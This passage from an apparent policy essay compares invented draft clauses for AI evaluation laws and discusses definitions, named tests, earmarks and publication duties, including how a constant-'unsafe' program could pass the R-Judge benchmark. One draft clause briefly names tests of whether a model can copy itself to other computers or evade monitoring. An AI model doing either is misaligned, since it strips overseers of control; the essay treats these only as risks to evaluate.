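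"Independent" is no clearer, because it could describe an outside firm that the developer chooses and pays, and that hopes for more business. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The first two drafts below borrow the idea that someone other than the developer picks the evaluator. All three drafts are invented, though they use thresholds and procedures from real rules.

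The fairness camp might write:

> The developer of an AI system that ranks or rejects people for jobs, credit or housing shall have an auditor chosen by the Department compare the system's selection rates by sex and race, using records of real applicants. The developer shall do this before selling the system and every year afterwards, and shall publish the results within 30 days. If any group's rate is below 80% of the highest, the developer shall not sell the system until it has corrected or justified the difference.

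The catastrophic-risk camp might write:

> Before using or releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the developer shall give a version without safeguards to an evaluator chosen by the Department. The evaluator shall test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, copy itself to other computers or evade monitoring. The evaluator shall report to the Department and publish a summary. The developer shall not use or release the model if any result exceeds the limits in Schedule 1.

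The national-security camp might write:

> At least 30 days before releasing a model that the Director of the National Security Agency has designated, the developer shall give cleared government staff access to it in a classified setting. The staff shall test how much the model could help hostile states or criminals attack computer networks or make weapons, and whether foreign spies could steal the model's weights. The staff shall report only to the Director, who may forbid the model's release abroad.

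None of the drafts needs the word "safety". The fairness draft also drops "frontier", because a small model can be used to reject job applicants as easily as a large one. The government staff in the national-security draft are independent of the developer but not of the government, which may want to use the model. Someone from the light-regulation camp could keep the original clause and change "shall" to "may".

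A legislature could pass the fairness draft alongside either of the others, since it covers different systems and needs different staff. The other two are harder to combine because, although both involve testing whether AI systems help with weapons, they differ on who may run the tests and read the results. Negotiators could give every camp all three drafts and ask which it would sign, then which it would fund first. A camp that would sign all three disagrees with the others only about funding. If a camp refuses to sign one, its reason will show which part of the draft is in dispute.

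### Six ways to fix the content

Drafters can write a definition into law. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the number of people hurt or the cost of the damage in a single incident, so an official cannot quietly change what the term means. But people can arrange to fall outside a definition. New York City's law on hiring tools covers only tools that play a dominant role in the decision, so an employer can conclude that the law does not apply if it gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight and lets a manager decide. A definition can also be too broad to be useful. The September 2026 order kept a definition of AI that covers spam filters.

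If Congress leaves a word undefined, judges may end up defining it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Federation of American Scientists lists the case among recent decisions that constrain the expertise and independence of federal agencies. Leaving a word undefined in a statute is therefore riskier than it used to be for a camp that trusts the agency's specialists.

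Legislators can also list an institution's tasks in law. The American testing centre's six tasks come from a statement by the Commerce Secretary, and a later secretary could replace them with another statement. Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026, would write the centre and its director's tasks into law, so removing a task would require a vote in Congress. The bill has not become law, and its name for the centre differs from the one the administration adopted that autumn. A name in law would be harder to replace, because the order to write "Super Intelligence" does not change the wording of statutes.

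An official can get round a list of priorities by neglecting some of them. Britain's AI Safety Institute officially had bias among its priorities from the start but published very little on it. Trump's AI Action Plan gave its American counterpart seventeen tasks, and with only about $15 million to spend, whoever assigns the staff decides which tasks get done.

Naming a test removes some of that discretion. New York's rules prescribe the formula for the impact ratio, so an auditor can't substitute a more flattering one. The danger is that a product can pass the test without having the quality that legislators wanted. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a clear example in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that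 are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 1.054 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower. If a law had set the pass mark at 0.65, a vendor could have passed with this program, which does not read the records.

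The choice of test can also decide which product ranks first. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on several benchmarks, running each model once. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect limited ability, since an agent that attempts a crime and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks measure different behaviour, so the disagreement does not make any of them invalid. A law should therefore name the harm as well as the test, and require the evaluator to explain how they relate.

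Funders can tie money to a purpose. The American centre's funding for 2026 was "up to" $10 million, a ceiling that guarantees no money to any particular kind of test. Obernolte's bill would authorise a larger yearly sum, but Congress would still have to appropriate it. Britain's Alignment Project is a separate fund for research on alignment, so managers cannot easily move its money to hacking tests. People can get round an earmark by relabelling their work. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to describe work on general ability as safety research when they apply for grants.

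A duty to publish lets outsiders see what an institution has done with its discretion. The American centre was told to publish "as appropriate", which did not prevent officials from stopping most of its reports. A deadline such as "within 60 days" would have been harder to avoid. New York's law does firmly require publication, but student investigators still found few audit reports, partly because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. A law therefore also needs to let an outsider check that decision and to specify what a report must contain at least, such as the model's version, the test and the score.

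Finally, a government can give each purpose its own body, so that work on bias and work on weapons do not compete for one director's attention. Britain did something like this when it left bias to other programmes, but those programmes lacked the AI Security Institute's early access to models, and the department that housed them soon disappeared. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists wants would separate different roles by keeping developers from choosing their own auditors. But paying its fees would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result might stay out.

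Listing a harm and requiring published results is probably the best combination. Outsiders then know what to look for and can check whether anyone did the work. Money and separate bodies help most when a purpose has powerful opponents inside the institution, as work on bias now does in Washington.

### What precision costs

Every added detail gives someone a reason not to sign. The White House accord of September 2026 might have lost some signatories if it had set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. Precise text also goes out of date. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses a model that gains dangerous abilities from a small amount of further training. Ren and colleagues found that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs now mostly track general ability, though they may once have measured something distinct. A law that named one of these tests would now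 reward companies for building more capable models.

Precise wording is worth these drawbacks when a text imposes penalties or takes away rights, because people need to know what they must do. It also matters more when the official who interprets an open word does not have to explain the choice to anyone. Open wording makes more sense when a text founds an institution whose computers and staff every camp can use, or when nobody yet knows how to measure the harm. It is safer if the camps can revisit the question soon, so an open mandate should have an end date.

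Drafters can avoid part of the trade-off because some parts of a clause go out of date faster than others. The harm, the recipient of the results and the consequence of failure can stay the same for decades. The tests and thresholds can go in a schedule that an official must revise in public every year. SB 53 partly does this by having California's technology department review definitions such as "frontier model" each year and recommend changes, although the legislature still has to adopt them.

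If a coalition can agree on only one addition to the invented clause, that addition could require evaluators to publish the list of harms they tested for, even when the results are secret. The national-security camp could accept this more easily than publishing scores. If the list didn't mention discrimination, a civil-rights group that had supported the law would know within a year that the law was not doing what the group wanted.
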